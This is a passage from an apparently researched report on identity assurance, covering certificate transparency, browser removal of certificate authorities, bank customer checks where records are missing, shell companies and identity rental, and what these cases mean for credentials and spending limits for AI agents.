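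To prove that C is in the tree, the log supplies the digest of D and the combined digest of A and B. The checker computes the digest of C, combines it with D's, combines the result with the digest for A and B, and checks whether the final digest matches the signed one at the top. A proof for a log of four certificates needs two digests, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of a billion certificates (about 2³⁰) therefore needs 30 digests, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

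A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so a log can't quietly remove or backdate entries. The log could still show one tree to the public and another to an intended victim, so monitors need to compare the signed digests they receive. In recent removals, Chrome has used the logs' timestamps to decide which certificates came after the cut-off, so an authority can't get around the cut-off by backdating a certificate.

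The logs detect false certificates but don't prevent them. Jeremy Rowley made this point in the debate on CNNIC that Barnes (2015) opened on Mozilla's mailing list, but he argued that compulsory logging would have exposed the certificates much sooner.

### Fina, 2025

Unauthorised certificates can appear in the logs without anyone acting on them, as happened with Fina, a Croatian authority. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates covering 1.1.1.1, the numeric address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. Cloudflare had not authorised any of them, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems.

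Fina revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes, but one issued in May 2025 remained valid for more than three months. Microsoft trusted Fina, while Apple, Google and Mozilla did not include it in their root stores. An attacker who had the private key and could redirect traffic might have impersonated Cloudflare's service to some Windows users. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. Fina said it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

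An outsider reported the certificates on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports sent directly to the company, then noticed a third on a public mailing list. Microsoft began blocking the certificates on 3 September, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

Cloudflare runs transparency logs and a monitoring service for its customers, yet it took 18 months to notice the false certificates for one of its best-known addresses. Its monitor did not send alerts about IP addresses. It also produced more alerts than staff could review, so Cloudflare had not turned it on for all of its own domain names. Few small businesses are likely to do better without help, since they have less expertise.

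The discovery also depended on Fina's choice to log the certificates. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't. A dishonest authority could have kept its certificates out of the logs, and those programs would still have accepted them.

### Limiting the damage

False certificates do less harm if they expire quickly. The CA/Browser Forum has agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in stages, to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Under the 47-day limit, Fina's certificate of 24 May 2025 would have expired by about 10 July instead of lasting until September. But Fina issued another certificate for 1.1.1.1 on 18 July, so shorter lifetimes don't stop an authority that repeats its mistake.

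Authorities must also check from several places on the internet that an applicant controls a web address. An attacker who diverts traffic near one checking computer can appear to control someone else's site, but fooling computers in several regions at once is harder. This protects an honest authority from being tricked, but it would not have helped with Fina, which skipped the check, or with DigiNotar, whose intruder controlled the servers.

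### Other reasons for removal

Browser makers have also removed authorities for reasons other than an attack. Google withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages in 2018, after finding that Symantec had not properly supervised partners who issued certificates on its behalf. In 2022 Mozilla and Microsoft stopped trusting new certificates from TrustCor because researchers had linked it to a company whose software secretly collected data from phones, although nobody had shown that TrustCor issued a false certificate. Chrome and Mozilla began rejecting new Entrust certificates in November 2024 after Entrust repeatedly failed to follow the rules. For similar reasons, Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock after July 2025.

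Russia's state root was never in the main root stores. The government created it in 2022, when sanctions led foreign authorities to stop serving many Russian sites. To avoid warnings on sites that use the root, Russians must either use a browser that accepts it, such as Yandex's, or install it themselves. Either way, they then face the same risk of interception as people in Kazakhstan.

### The dispute over Article 45

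The European Union has challenged browser makers' freedom to decide which authorities to trust. Article 45 of its revised eIDAS regulation, the 2024 law that also created the EU's identity wallets, requires browsers to recognise *qualified website authentication certificates* and show users the website owner's identity. To get one of these certificates, the owner must prove its legal identity to an issuer that a member state supervises.

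Supporters, including the European Commission, argue that people should be able to see which company runs a site, since an ordinary certificate may show only that its holder controls the site's address. They also object that a few companies, most of them American, decide whether an issuer under European supervision is acceptable. Qualified issuers undergo audits and answer to a regulator, but a browser maker can remove an authority for any reason.

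Hundreds of security researchers opposed the provision in a 2023 open letter. They feared that a government could have an issuer it supervised make certificates for interception, and that browsers could not stop it quickly. The final law lets a browser maker take precautions when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. But the browser maker must notify the authorities, and if the regulator decides to leave the issuer's status in place, the regulator can ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

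Hurst notes that Fina was on the EU's list of issuers approved for qualified certificates when it made its mistakes. He also argues that many of these issuers' auditors have little expertise in certificates. The Fina case supports his warning that official approval cannot replace the power to remove an issuer, though Microsoft's root programme had also accepted Fina.

The law has been in force since May 2024. Its preamble preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure web traffic, and they have cited this to argue that identity should be handled separately from encryption. Under a European technical standard, a website can do this by securing the connection with an ordinary certificate and presenting a second, qualified one that gives the owner's legal name. In September 2025 browser makers were still negotiating over the separation, and none of the main browsers used the EU's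 list to decide which encrypted connections to accept, according to Unmitigated Risk.

Using one certificate for a company's name and another for its encrypted connections seems the best compromise. The state can then vouch for the name, which its company registers make it well placed to do, without gaining the power to intercept traffic. The displayed name may still mislead people, since a fraudster can register a company with a similar name and obtain a genuine certificate for it.

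### What made removal possible

Grooten argued after the CNNIC case that the certificate system was broken in theory but corrected its errors well in practice. The public did not notice DigiNotar's first false certificate for seven weeks, or Fina's for 18 months, so the system corrects errors well only after someone notices them. Browser makers could then act because they had public evidence, owners could recognise false certificates for their own names, a few gatekeepers controlled most browsers, and customers could switch to other issuers. Civil identity systems lack most of these advantages.

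A false web certificate carries the signature of the authority that issued it, so the authority can't easily deny responsibility. Anyone can inspect the certificate without learning much about a private person. Passport chips are signed too, but publishing passports and birth records so that strangers could check them for errors would reveal the personal details of everyone in them.

A civil registry could instead publish a hash tree of its records, with a random secret mixed into each digest so that nobody could guess the name behind it. The registry would then find it hard to add a record of a birth from twenty years ago without revealing when it made the entry. This would help against clerks who alter old books, but not against false births that clerks register today or false entries that predate the tree, such as those that Soviet operatives may have planted in Brazil.

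**Owners who complain.** Google had good reason to object to a false certificate for its address, and a real person could object if a registry alerted them that someone had obtained a passport in their name. Victor Muller Ferreira, the invented Brazilian, did not exist and so could not complain. Fina's certificates show the same difference. At least one named both the address 1.1.1.1 and a fictional Zagreb company, TEST D.D. People found the problem through the address because it belonged to someone, but no real TEST D.D. existed to notice the use of its name.

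The same limit applies to the companies that Arbel and colleagues would let AIs run. Their proposal would have every action by such a company carry a digital certificate unique to it. With a public log, the owner could spot a certificate that an impostor had obtained. But if the registry had accepted an invented owner at the start, nobody would have a reason to report the certificate.

Four companies can protect most web users from a bad certificate authority by updating their software. In contrast, thousands of banks, border services and websites decide separately whether to accept a passport, and many never learn what the others know. A small group of platforms could come to control which agent credentials are accepted. They could then remove a bad issuer quickly, but they could also exclude an honest one by mistake or for commercial reasons. Switching platforms might also be harder for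 an agent's principal than switching browsers is for a web user.

Who pays the gatekeeper also matters. Browser makers answer mainly to their users, while a certification business depends on fees from those it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman of TRUSTe, which sold websites a seal for their privacy practices. Edelman found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Chan and colleagues add that TRUSTe often skipped the checks it claimed to make.

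Dishonest websites have more to gain from looking respectable, so they may be more likely than honest ones to buy a trust seal. Suppose 10% of 900 honest sites and half of 100 dishonest sites buy a seal that requires only lax checks. Then 50 of the 140 sites with the seal (36%) are dishonest, compared with 50 of the 860 without it (about 6%). A voluntary "verified agent" badge could attract dishonest customers in the same way unless an independent party checked the issuer's work.

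**Rival issuers.** DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates elsewhere, so its removal was inconvenient but tolerable for honest site owners. Today a website can get a certificate free within minutes. A citizen can't choose another passport office when other countries stop trusting the one at home. Browser makers can reduce the harm of removal by accepting older certificates until they expire. Relying parties can likewise accept passports issued before an office became unreliable, as the United States does for those from Sana'a, but this doesn't help people who need their first passport after the cut-off.

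Limiting what an issuer may vouch for can be a milder remedy than removal, as in ANSSI's case. Restricting ANSSI to French web addresses protected every site with another ending, because software can check the address to see whether ANSSI may certify it. Passport offices have a similar limit, since each can vouch only for its own citizens. But a corrupt office can create false citizenship records, as in Libya, so the limit protects other countries' passports without making the office's own more reliable.

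For agent credentials, a public log would be most useful against impersonation. If Norvane were an honest company and someone had obtained a credential in its name, a monitor could alert Norvane before the seller in Lisbon shipped the pumps. The alert would not help if Norvane's director were invented, because it would go to the fraudster who had set up the company.

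## Bank customer checks where official records are missing

Browser makers mostly either accept an issuer or remove it, but a bank that doubts a customer's papers can open an account and limit what the customer can do with it.

Banks' duties come from standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards. Bankers call the duties "know your customer" rules, while the FATF calls them *customer due diligence*. A bank must:

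1. Identify the customer and verify the identity with documents or data from a reliable, independent source.
2. Find out who ultimately owns or controls a customer that is a company, and take reasonable steps to verify that too.
3. Understand what the customer wants the account for.
4. Watch the account to see whether the transactions fit what it knows about the customer.

A bank that cannot meet these duties must turn the customer away and consider reporting a suspicion to the authorities. The first duty is the hardest to meet where records are missing. A shopkeeper's name may be known to all the neighbours, but a bank will struggle to convince a regulator that they are a reliable source. The fourth duty helps because it gives the bank new evidence every month, whereas a passport check happens once.

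### What the rules allow when documents are weak

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) allows the required proof to vary between customers. Its *Guidance on Digital ID* (2020) helps banks decide whether a digital identity system is good enough for customer checks. The ITU (2020), the UN's telecommunications agency, published slides on the guidance that list three questions. Has the government authorised the system for this use? Does the bank know the system's *assurance levels* (how much confidence its checks justify)? Do those levels suit the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing?

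When that risk is low, weaker identity proofing is acceptable. WiredGov's *FAFT issues Guidelines on Digital ID* summarises the advice that banks can offer tiers of service to match different levels of assurance, where national law permits. The FATF's standards also let a bank open a low-risk account first and verify the customer later, for instance when transactions pass a set amount. A bank that suspects a crime may not use these simplified checks.

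In 2025 the FATF updated its guidance on financial inclusion, after changing its standards to stress that controls should be proportionate to risk. Its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, had said that most people who are shut out of banking for lack of money or documents "are not higher risk". The guidance describes how banks in Singapore offer limited accounts to higher-risk customers, such as people convicted of serious financial crimes, and monitor them more closely. If banks can manage the risk from these customers with limits and monitoring, a missing birth certificate is a weak reason to refuse someone an account.

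But the guidance mostly gives banks permission, and they have little reason to use it. A regulator may fine a bank for accepting the wrong customer, but when a bank refuses an honest one, the harm falls on that person.

### Sending money to Somalia

Somalia had no central monetary authority from the outbreak of civil war in 1991 until its central bank reopened in 2009. Private companies handled money transfers in its absence. Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year, roughly half of national income, according to *Detailed Recommendations to Reduce and Manage Risk at the 'Last Mile'* (Makin, Clark and Lonie, 2015), a design study for a safer transfer system.

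A sender in London pays a transfer company, which checks the sender's identity and tells its agent in Somalia to pay the recipient. The company settles the debt separately, usually through an affiliate in Dubai, as the UK Government's *UK–Somalia Safer Corridor Initiative* (2015) explains. It needs a British bank to move the money out of the country, and that bank sees the payments to Dubai but not who collects the cash.

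Money transfer companies often could not identify recipients in Somalia. Makin and colleagues estimated that in some parts of the country more than half of recipients had no identity documents, and the companies' agents did not always formally confirm who was collecting the money. Without fully identifying senders and recipients, the companies could not set limits for each person or watch for suspicious patterns.

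### Barclays and Dahabshiil

In May 2013 the British bank Barclays said it would close the accounts of Dahabshiil, the largest Somali money transfer company, and some 250 others, according to Hiiraan Online. Mondaq's *Update On Money Service Businesses* (2014) reports that an internal review had led Barclays to reduce its business with such companies, particularly those sending money to Somalia. Barclays said it feared unwittingly helping criminals and being fined for it, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. Dahabshiil complained that Barclays had not consulted it, despite having served it for more than fifteen years.

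Dahabshiil sued Barclays under competition law, arguing that the bank was abusing a dominant position. On 5 November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013) explains that the judge found a serious case to try on whether banking for money transfer companies was a separate market and whether Barclays dominated it. A trial would also have examined Barclays' defence that the closure was objectively justified.

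The two companies settled in April 2014, before the trial, and Barclays agreed to keep the account open while Dahabshiil looked for another bank, according to Retail Banker International's *Barclays UK agrees deal on Somali remittances*. No court decided whether Dahabshiil's customer checks were good enough. Dahabshiil could challenge the closure only by arguing about Barclays' share of a market, and a transfer company using a smaller bank could not have made that argument.

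### Whether leaving a country reduces crime

When banks drop whole countries or kinds of business instead of judging each customer, regulators call it *de-risking*. It has been widespread. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. They also found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, so the withdrawal followed risk to some extent.

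Oxfam warned in the Barclays case that closures would drive transfers underground. The UK Government said in October 2015 that it had seen no evidence that the flow of money to Somalia had been interrupted. Both may have been right, since money can keep flowing through less visible routes. Estimates of the flow were also too uncertain to show such a shift. Oxfam put British transfers to Somalia at more than £100 million a year, while the government put them at $500 million, about three times as much.

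In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending for Congress, published interviews with 12 companies that sent money to Somalia, Haiti, Liberia or Nepal. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them in the previous ten years. Nine had started moving some money outside the banking system, for example with cash couriers. The office reported that the US Treasury could not measure the overall effect because its data did not separate transfers made through banks from those made outside them.

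The Anti-Tribalism Movement's *Impact of Covid on remittances* found that many Somali money transfer companies had been unable to open British bank accounts since 2013, so they could not take payments online.

De-risking protects the bank that leaves. It may also prevent some crime, because cash is bulky and couriers can be robbed or searched. But senders still have relatives to support, and a courier leaves fewer records than a bank transfer. The evidence therefore suggests that de-risking is more likely to hide transfers than to reduce criminal ones, although nobody has measured the criminal share before and after a closure.

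### The pilot for safer transfers

The British government feared in late 2014 that the route to Somalia might collapse and planned an emergency scheme, the Safer Corridor Pilot. Makin and colleagues proposed starting with about 500 customers in two places. A transfer would work like this:

1. The transfer company registers the recipient, records a photograph and another biometric such as a fingerprint, and issues a contactless card.
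2. The sender in Britain names that card when paying.
3. The recipient presents the card and the biometric to an agent in Somalia.
4. An independent body records the payment and gives it a risk rating.
5. The transfer company decides whether to pay out.

The biometric would show when one person had registered twice, even with different companies. Banks and transfer companies could then set limits for each recipient, which they could not do before.

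A company might still have hidden some payments from the independent body. Makin and colleagues therefore suggested that the British bank clear each company's transfers only up to the total the body had recorded, so that the company would lose money on every unrecorded payment.

To satisfy the banks, the design would have registered only recipients with recognised identity documents, which would have excluded more than half of the people in some areas. Makin and colleagues acknowledged that the equipment could have done more. They wrote that the restriction "effectively transfers risk to the issuer" of the documents, but it shifted the blame more than the risk, because a British bank would still have had to pay its own fine if a Somali passport office made a mistake.

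The government never activated the pilot, because transfers continued without it. It turned to longer-term work on supervision instead. In October 2015 the World Bank (2015) began looking for a firm to act as a "Trusted Agent" and help Somalia's central bank supervise transfer companies.

### Somalia's new identity card

Somalia has since built the kind of issuer that British banks wanted. A March 2023 law established the National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA), which gives each person a unique number and records their biometrics. Its identity card was free as of April 2026, according to *Application process and identity verification*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). NIRA has also built a platform, Hubiye, that lets banks verify customers.

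The Central Bank of Somalia's *Strengthening KYC and Real-Time ID Verification in the Banking Sector* (2025) requires a NIRA card to open a new bank account from 1 September 2025. Biometric Update's *Somalia makes national digital ID mandatory for banking transactions from Sept 1* reports that the rule applied first in Benadir, the region around Mogadishu, and then in the rest of the country.

Few people had any such document when the rule took effect. CoinGeek's *Somalia mandates digital ID, Sri Lanka plans 2026 launch* cites NIRA's estimate that less than 20% of Somalia's some 20 million citizens had a legal identity. The government aims to issue 15 million cards in four years, which would require more than 10,000 a day. The EUAA reports that by March 2026 banks had become the card's biggest users, with just over 23,000 electronic checks, or about one for every 870 people.

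More than 70% of Somalis already use mobile money services such as EVC Plus for everyday payments, according to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Instead of formal identification, these services often rely on phone numbers and on people in the community who can vouch for the customer. Such checks would not satisfy a British bank, but the services have reached far more people than the card has.

The card will help Somalis whose banks and relatives abroad need better evidence. But requiring it everywhere may, in the short term, turn away honest people who managed without it, and it makes the whole banking system depend on one authority for proof of identity. WardheerNews' *Federal Government Tightens National ID Rules* (July 2026) reported stricter federal requirements that raised questions for Puntland and Somaliland. Somaliland declared independence in 1991, and Puntland stopped recognising the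 federal government in 2024. People in both regions may find, as many Yemenis have, that their access to a bank depends on which government issued their card.

### Accounts with limits

Several countries let people open a bank account on weak evidence if they accept limits on its use. Nigeria's central bank introduced three tiers in January 2013:

| Tier | Evidence of identity | Largest single deposit | Largest balance |
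|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A photograph and basic details, which the bank need not verify | 20,000 naira (about $130 at the time) | 200,000 naira (about $1,300) |
| 2 | Details that the bank checks against official records | 50,000 naira (about $320) | 400,000 naira (about $2,500) |
| 3 | Full customer checks | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Customers in the lowest tier could not send money abroad or move more than 30,000 naira a day by phone. The central bank has since changed some of the figures.

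A balance limit does little to restrict how much money passes through an account. Someone who received 30,000 naira and sent it on every day would move 10.95 million naira in a year, about 55 times the largest balance allowed. The daily limit therefore matters more against money laundering, while the balance limit reduces what a customer can lose if the account is frozen or robbed.

The tiers did not bring many more Nigerians into the financial system at first. Surveys by EFInA, a Nigerian research group, found that 39.7% of adults used no financial services in 2012, before the reform, and 41.6% used none in 2016. By 2023 the share had fallen to 26%, probably in part because of banking apps and street agents. Easier document requirements do not help people who have no money to deposit or live a day's journey from a branch.

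Abuse is harder to measure, but Nigeria's later rules suggest that the central bank was worried about it. In December 2023 it ordered banks to link every account, including those in the lowest tier, to a national identity number or a bank verification number. Banks issue the verification number after taking a customer's fingerprints and photograph, and each person should have only one. In April 2024 the central bank told several large financial technology companies to stop enrolling customers for some weeks, amid concern about their checks.

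Nigeria at first asked its poorest bank customers for almost no proof of identity. Ten years later, it asked them to prove that they did not already have an account under another name. Without that proof, someone who reached the limit on one account could open another.

The economists Xavier Giné, Jessica Goldberg and Dean Yang tested this kind of proof with a lender to paprika farmers in Malawi, which had no national identity system at the time. The lender fingerprinted a randomly chosen group of borrowers and explained that it would recognise anyone who defaulted and came back under a new name. Repayment rose substantially among the farmers most likely to default and did not change among the rest. The fingerprints could not show whether a farmer's name was true, but they worked because the farmers would need another loan and could not borrow again under another name.

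### Refugee documents at banks

Refugees often cannot ask their own state for proof of identity. Under the FATF's 2020 guidance, an international organisation with the right mandate, such as the UN refugee agency, can supply proof of a refugee's official identity. A bank in a country that follows this guidance can rely on the agency's registration document.

Host governments can also vouch for people waiting for a decision on asylum. In 2015 Germany's financial regulator let banks open basic accounts for asylum seekers with papers from an immigration office, if the papers had a photograph, a signature and an official seal. The FATF describes a process designed by Sweden's bankers' association and migration agency, in which the agency confirms an applicant's identity to the bank online. This means the bank does not have to judge an unfamiliar document.

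In Jordan, refugees have collected cash aid from bank machines with an iris scan instead of a card. The scan matches the person at the machine to someone a UN agency registered, which is often all an aid payment requires. But the agency may have had only the refugee's word for their name or date of birth. Its biometric records can therefore be more reliable for telling two refugees apart than for confirming either one's name.

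These documents work only where banks choose or are required to accept them, and a branch clerk who has never seen one may still refuse it. A refugee who moves to another country may have to start again, because banks there cannot consult the previous host country's records.

### Spending limits for AI agents

A website could treat agents as Nigeria treated its lowest tier of bank customers and let any agent buy on credit up to a small limit, whoever is behind it. If the limit is $50 a day, one dishonest agent can cost the website at most $50 a day. But a hidden operator with 1,000 agents can cost it $50,000 a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

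A limit for each person would be much tighter. At $50 a day per national number, someone with the 19 numbers from the forged record in Tripoli could spend $950 a day, no matter how many agents they used. But such a limit requires proof that the people behind the agents are distinct, which the weakest issuers cannot provide. Nigeria's bank verification number provides that proof within Nigerian banks, but it cannot show that a customer also holds a Libyan number under another name.

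The website could instead limit its total exposure to each issuer, much as banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower. If the website allows $5,000 a day in unpaid orders from all agents whose principals rely on one issuer, the operator with 1,000 agents can take at most $5,000 a day through that issuer, even if every credential is false. The website doesn't need to know which agents the operator controls.

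One way to set the limit is to start from the loss that the website can bear. If it can bear an average loss of *L* a day from an issuer's customers, and a share *f* of their spending is fraudulent, the limit is

*B* = *L* / *f*

With a tolerable loss of $1,000, an issuer with 1% fraud gets a limit of $100,000 and an issuer with 20% fraud gets $5,000. The formula assumes that future fraud will resemble past fraud. A fraudster who obtains false credentials from the better issuer could take up to $100,000 before the website reacts, so the website's operator should also check whether it could survive losing all of *B*.

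The limit also restricts honest customers of the weak issuer. Suppose 400 of them each want to spend $50 on the same day. The limit covers only 100 of these orders, so the other 300 customers must wait or pay in advance even if nobody cheats. If the operator's 1,000 agents also place orders and the website accepts orders at random, honest customers will get about 29 of the 100 places. If the website accepts orders as they arrive, the agents can take all 100 places just after midnight.

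The website could reserve part of the limit for customers who have paid their bills before. That would reward honest behaviour, much as the lender in Malawi did, but it would leave new customers competing for the rest. A patient fraudster could still qualify by paying a few small bills.

Each website's limit also caps only that website's losses. If 200 websites each allow $5,000, the same operator can take $1 million in total. To prevent this, an organisation that sees orders across many websites, such as a payment network, would have to keep a combined total for each operator. That organisation would learn a great deal about who buys what, and it could cut off an issuer's customers from all those websites at once.

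A limit on each issuer is still less severe than Barclays' approach, because some of the issuer's customers can keep trading, and the website can keep collecting evidence about them and raise the limit if they pay reliably. The seller in Lisbon could have used this method without investigating Norvane's director. With a limit of €5,000 on total unpaid orders from companies in Norvane's home register, the seller would have asked for at least €35,000 of the €40,000 before shipping the pumps. An honest company from the same country would have faced the same demand, and might have lost the order to a competitor whose register the seller trusted.

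## Straw persons and shell companies

A company register can be accurate and still lead an investigator to someone who knows nothing about the crime. In December 2009 officials in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran, in breach of international sanctions. A New Zealand company had leased the plane. The company's director, Lu Zhang, was a real person registered under her own name. A court convicted her of 74 counts of giving a false address but soon released her because she clearly knew of no other crimes, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman recount in *Global Shell Games*.

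A straw principal is correctly named as the person behind an AI agent but does not control it, just as Zhang was correctly named but did not control her company. Victor Muller Ferreira, the invented Brazilian, had no childhood, so police could look for the gap in his records. But a straw person has a real birth certificate and a matching face, and can answer questions on a video call, so more careful passport offices would not expose them. Victims of impersonation are real too, but they may complain if they learn that someone has used their name, whereas a paid straw has good reason to keep quiet.

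A principal may also control its agent but own nothing that a victim could recover. Shell companies, which have a legal identity but no real business, make it easy to create both problems. Most are lawful, and many only hold shares in other companies. But a shell's director may be a *nominee*, someone who lends their name to the position, and its owner can keep the money elsewhere. If Norvane is a shell like this, the seller in Lisbon could find its director, win in court and still collect nothing.

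### Shopping for an anonymous company

International rules require that authorities be able to find a company's *beneficial owner*, the person who really owns or controls it. In practice, this often depends on corporate service providers, businesses that set up companies for customers. Findley and colleagues tested whether these providers check who their customers are, and describe the test in a report also called *Global Shell Games*.

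The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and asked about the price, and nearly all asked which identity documents they would need. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. Some consultants came from low-corruption countries such as Denmark. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third group had links to countries associated with terrorism.

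Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for none. One provider offered, for an extra $25, to form a company anonymously for a customer with the terrorism profile.

The researchers also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to be offered a company without showing any identification. The table adds the chance of at least one such offer from 20 enquiries. If the average is *n*, this chance is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)²⁰, assuming that providers decide independently.

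| Providers' location | Average approaches per anonymous offer | Chance of an offer from 20 enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 94% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 82% |
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 56% |

Tax havens did best, but even there someone who sent 20 emails would probably succeed. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the providers that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. The 1,722 American providers asked for certified identity papers in only ten replies.

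Obvious signs of corruption risk made little difference. In the international sample, a low-risk customer had to approach an average of 11.5 providers, and a customer with the corruption profile had to approach 11.3. The terrorism profile raised the number to 18.5, partly because fewer providers replied.

The researchers asked for offers but did not buy the companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. The gap between rich and developing countries is also less certain than the tax havens' lead. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of around 10 for rich countries instead of 7.8, much closer to the developing countries' 12.

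That paper also reports a second round of enquiries in 2020 and 2021. Getting an anonymous offer took about 10 approaches worldwide, compared with 11 a decade earlier. The change is small and the two groups of providers differed, but there was no sign of improvement. In the meantime, several governments had created registers of beneficial owners, often without checking the entries. Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and controlling owners to prove their identity. That should keep out invented names, but a nominee like Lu Zhang could pass the check with her own passport.

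### What banks asked for

A shell company usually needs a bank account, so a bank can ask who controls the company. In a later experiment, the same researchers set up a dozen real companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks, according to Findley and colleagues' replication data. Some companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, while others looked harmless.

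Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only slightly, if at all, between risky and harmless companies, and paid little attention to how much money a customer would bring. The researchers suggest that banks may follow routines instead of weighing each case.

For straw principals, the wording of the banks' requests matters most. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say it had to be the beneficial owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the study. A nominee director's passport would have satisfied those requests. Banks may ask more before they open an account, but a bank that starts by asking for any representative's papers may never learn that someone else is in charge.

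### Strong states can be weak points

Someone can get a straw company in a rich country without bribing an official. Researchers found that providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most likely in the United States to offer untraceable companies, but they found no provider in the Cayman Islands willing to do so. A website that set credit limits by each country's general reputation might therefore give a high limit to the companies that are hardest to trace.

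The experiments tested company formation, not civil registration, so they aren't evidence that American birth records are less accurate than Libya's. A country can be good at recording births and poor at recording who controls its companies. Relying parties need to rate the two kinds of record separately, and to ask the same questions about a company's owner even when the company is from a respected country.

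### A second "Stripe, Inc"

A genuine company can also mislead people by its name alone. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payment company, which is registered in Delaware. He then obtained an Extended Validation certificate, a web certificate that an authority issues only after checking the legal entity behind a site.

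Registering the company cost $100 and the certificate cost $77. Carroll said he spent less than an hour on the work and the whole process took about 48 hours (quoted in Bramus, 2018, *Extended Validation Is Broken*). Apple's Safari browser showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address (Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*), so a fraudster would not have needed a convincing address.

Carroll owned his company and used the site to explain the problem, so he was not a straw person, and the certificate was accurate. Helme's *The power to revoke lies with the CA* quotes the rules for these certificates, under which a certificate gives no assurance that a company is "trustworthy, honest, or reputable in its business dealings".

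The authorities still struggled to decide what to do. Comodo, which had issued the certificate, revoked it in March 2018. GoDaddy issued another in April and revoked it overnight. Comodo CA (2018) later apologised, saying that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. Hardeman (2018) opened a mailing-list debate titled *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, in which some participants objected that a famous company has no better right to a shared name than a small one. Hardeman suggested publishing applications so that others could object before an authority issued the certificate. That could catch some impostors, but it would also let large companies obstruct small ones.

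In 2019 Chrome and Firefox made the names less prominent by moving them from the address bar to a panel that users have to open. The Chrome Security UX team explained that people did not seem to act more cautiously when the name was missing. Mozilla's announcement, which Thayer forwarded in *Intent to Ship* (2019), also cited Carroll's demonstration.

Software could do better than people here. The certificate rules require a registration number or similar detail that distinguishes one company from another, and an agent could compare it with the one it expects. This works only if the agent already knows which company it is looking for. A seller taking a first order from Norvane has no earlier number to check against.

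### Certificates for malware

Criminals make money from company identities through *code signing*. A software publisher signs its program, and Windows uses a certificate to check the signature and show the publisher's name, so malware with a valid signature looks less suspicious.

Dumitras and colleagues (2018) studied four leading black-market sellers of code signing certificates. According to Help Net Security's *Underground vendors can reliably obtain code signing certificates from CAs*, the researchers concluded that specialist sellers could reliably get the certificates directly from certificate authorities. Recorded Future reported prices from $299 to $1,599 in *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise*.

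It is less clear how the sellers passed the identity checks. *Black Market of Code signings certs*, an OWASP slide deck that covers the research, offers "shell or impersonated companies" as a hypothesis. Recorded Future believed that criminals were using real business owners' details without their knowledge, which would be impersonation. The remedy depends on which method was used, because alerts from a public log would help an impersonated business but would not expose a shell company.

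The problem spans many authorities and countries. *Understanding the status and strategies of the code signing abuse ecosystem* identifies 43,286 abused certificates that 46 authorities issued to holders in 114 countries.

### Americans who rented out their names

North Korea has used other people's identities on a large scale to get its citizens remote IT jobs, because sanctions and employers' checks would normally keep them out. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a helper connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice announced searches in 16 states of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms", where helpers keep these computers.

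Many of the identities are stolen. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. According to the Justice Department, the scheme she took part in used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

Other Americans took part willingly. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three men who had let overseas workers use their identities and had kept employers' laptops at home. Two of them also took drug tests in the workers' place. One of the three, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others received at least $3,450 and $4,500. The three men's known payments came to less than 5% of the roughly $1.28 million the workers earned in salaries.

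Strangers have also been able to buy such identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that let remote workers buy or rent accounts in other people's names. In February 2026 a US court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Helpers can also set up companies. In a case the Justice Department announced in June 2025, prosecutors said two men in New Jersey had created shell companies with websites and bank accounts to make the workers appear to belong to American businesses. The workers used more than 80 Americans' identities to get jobs at over 100 companies.

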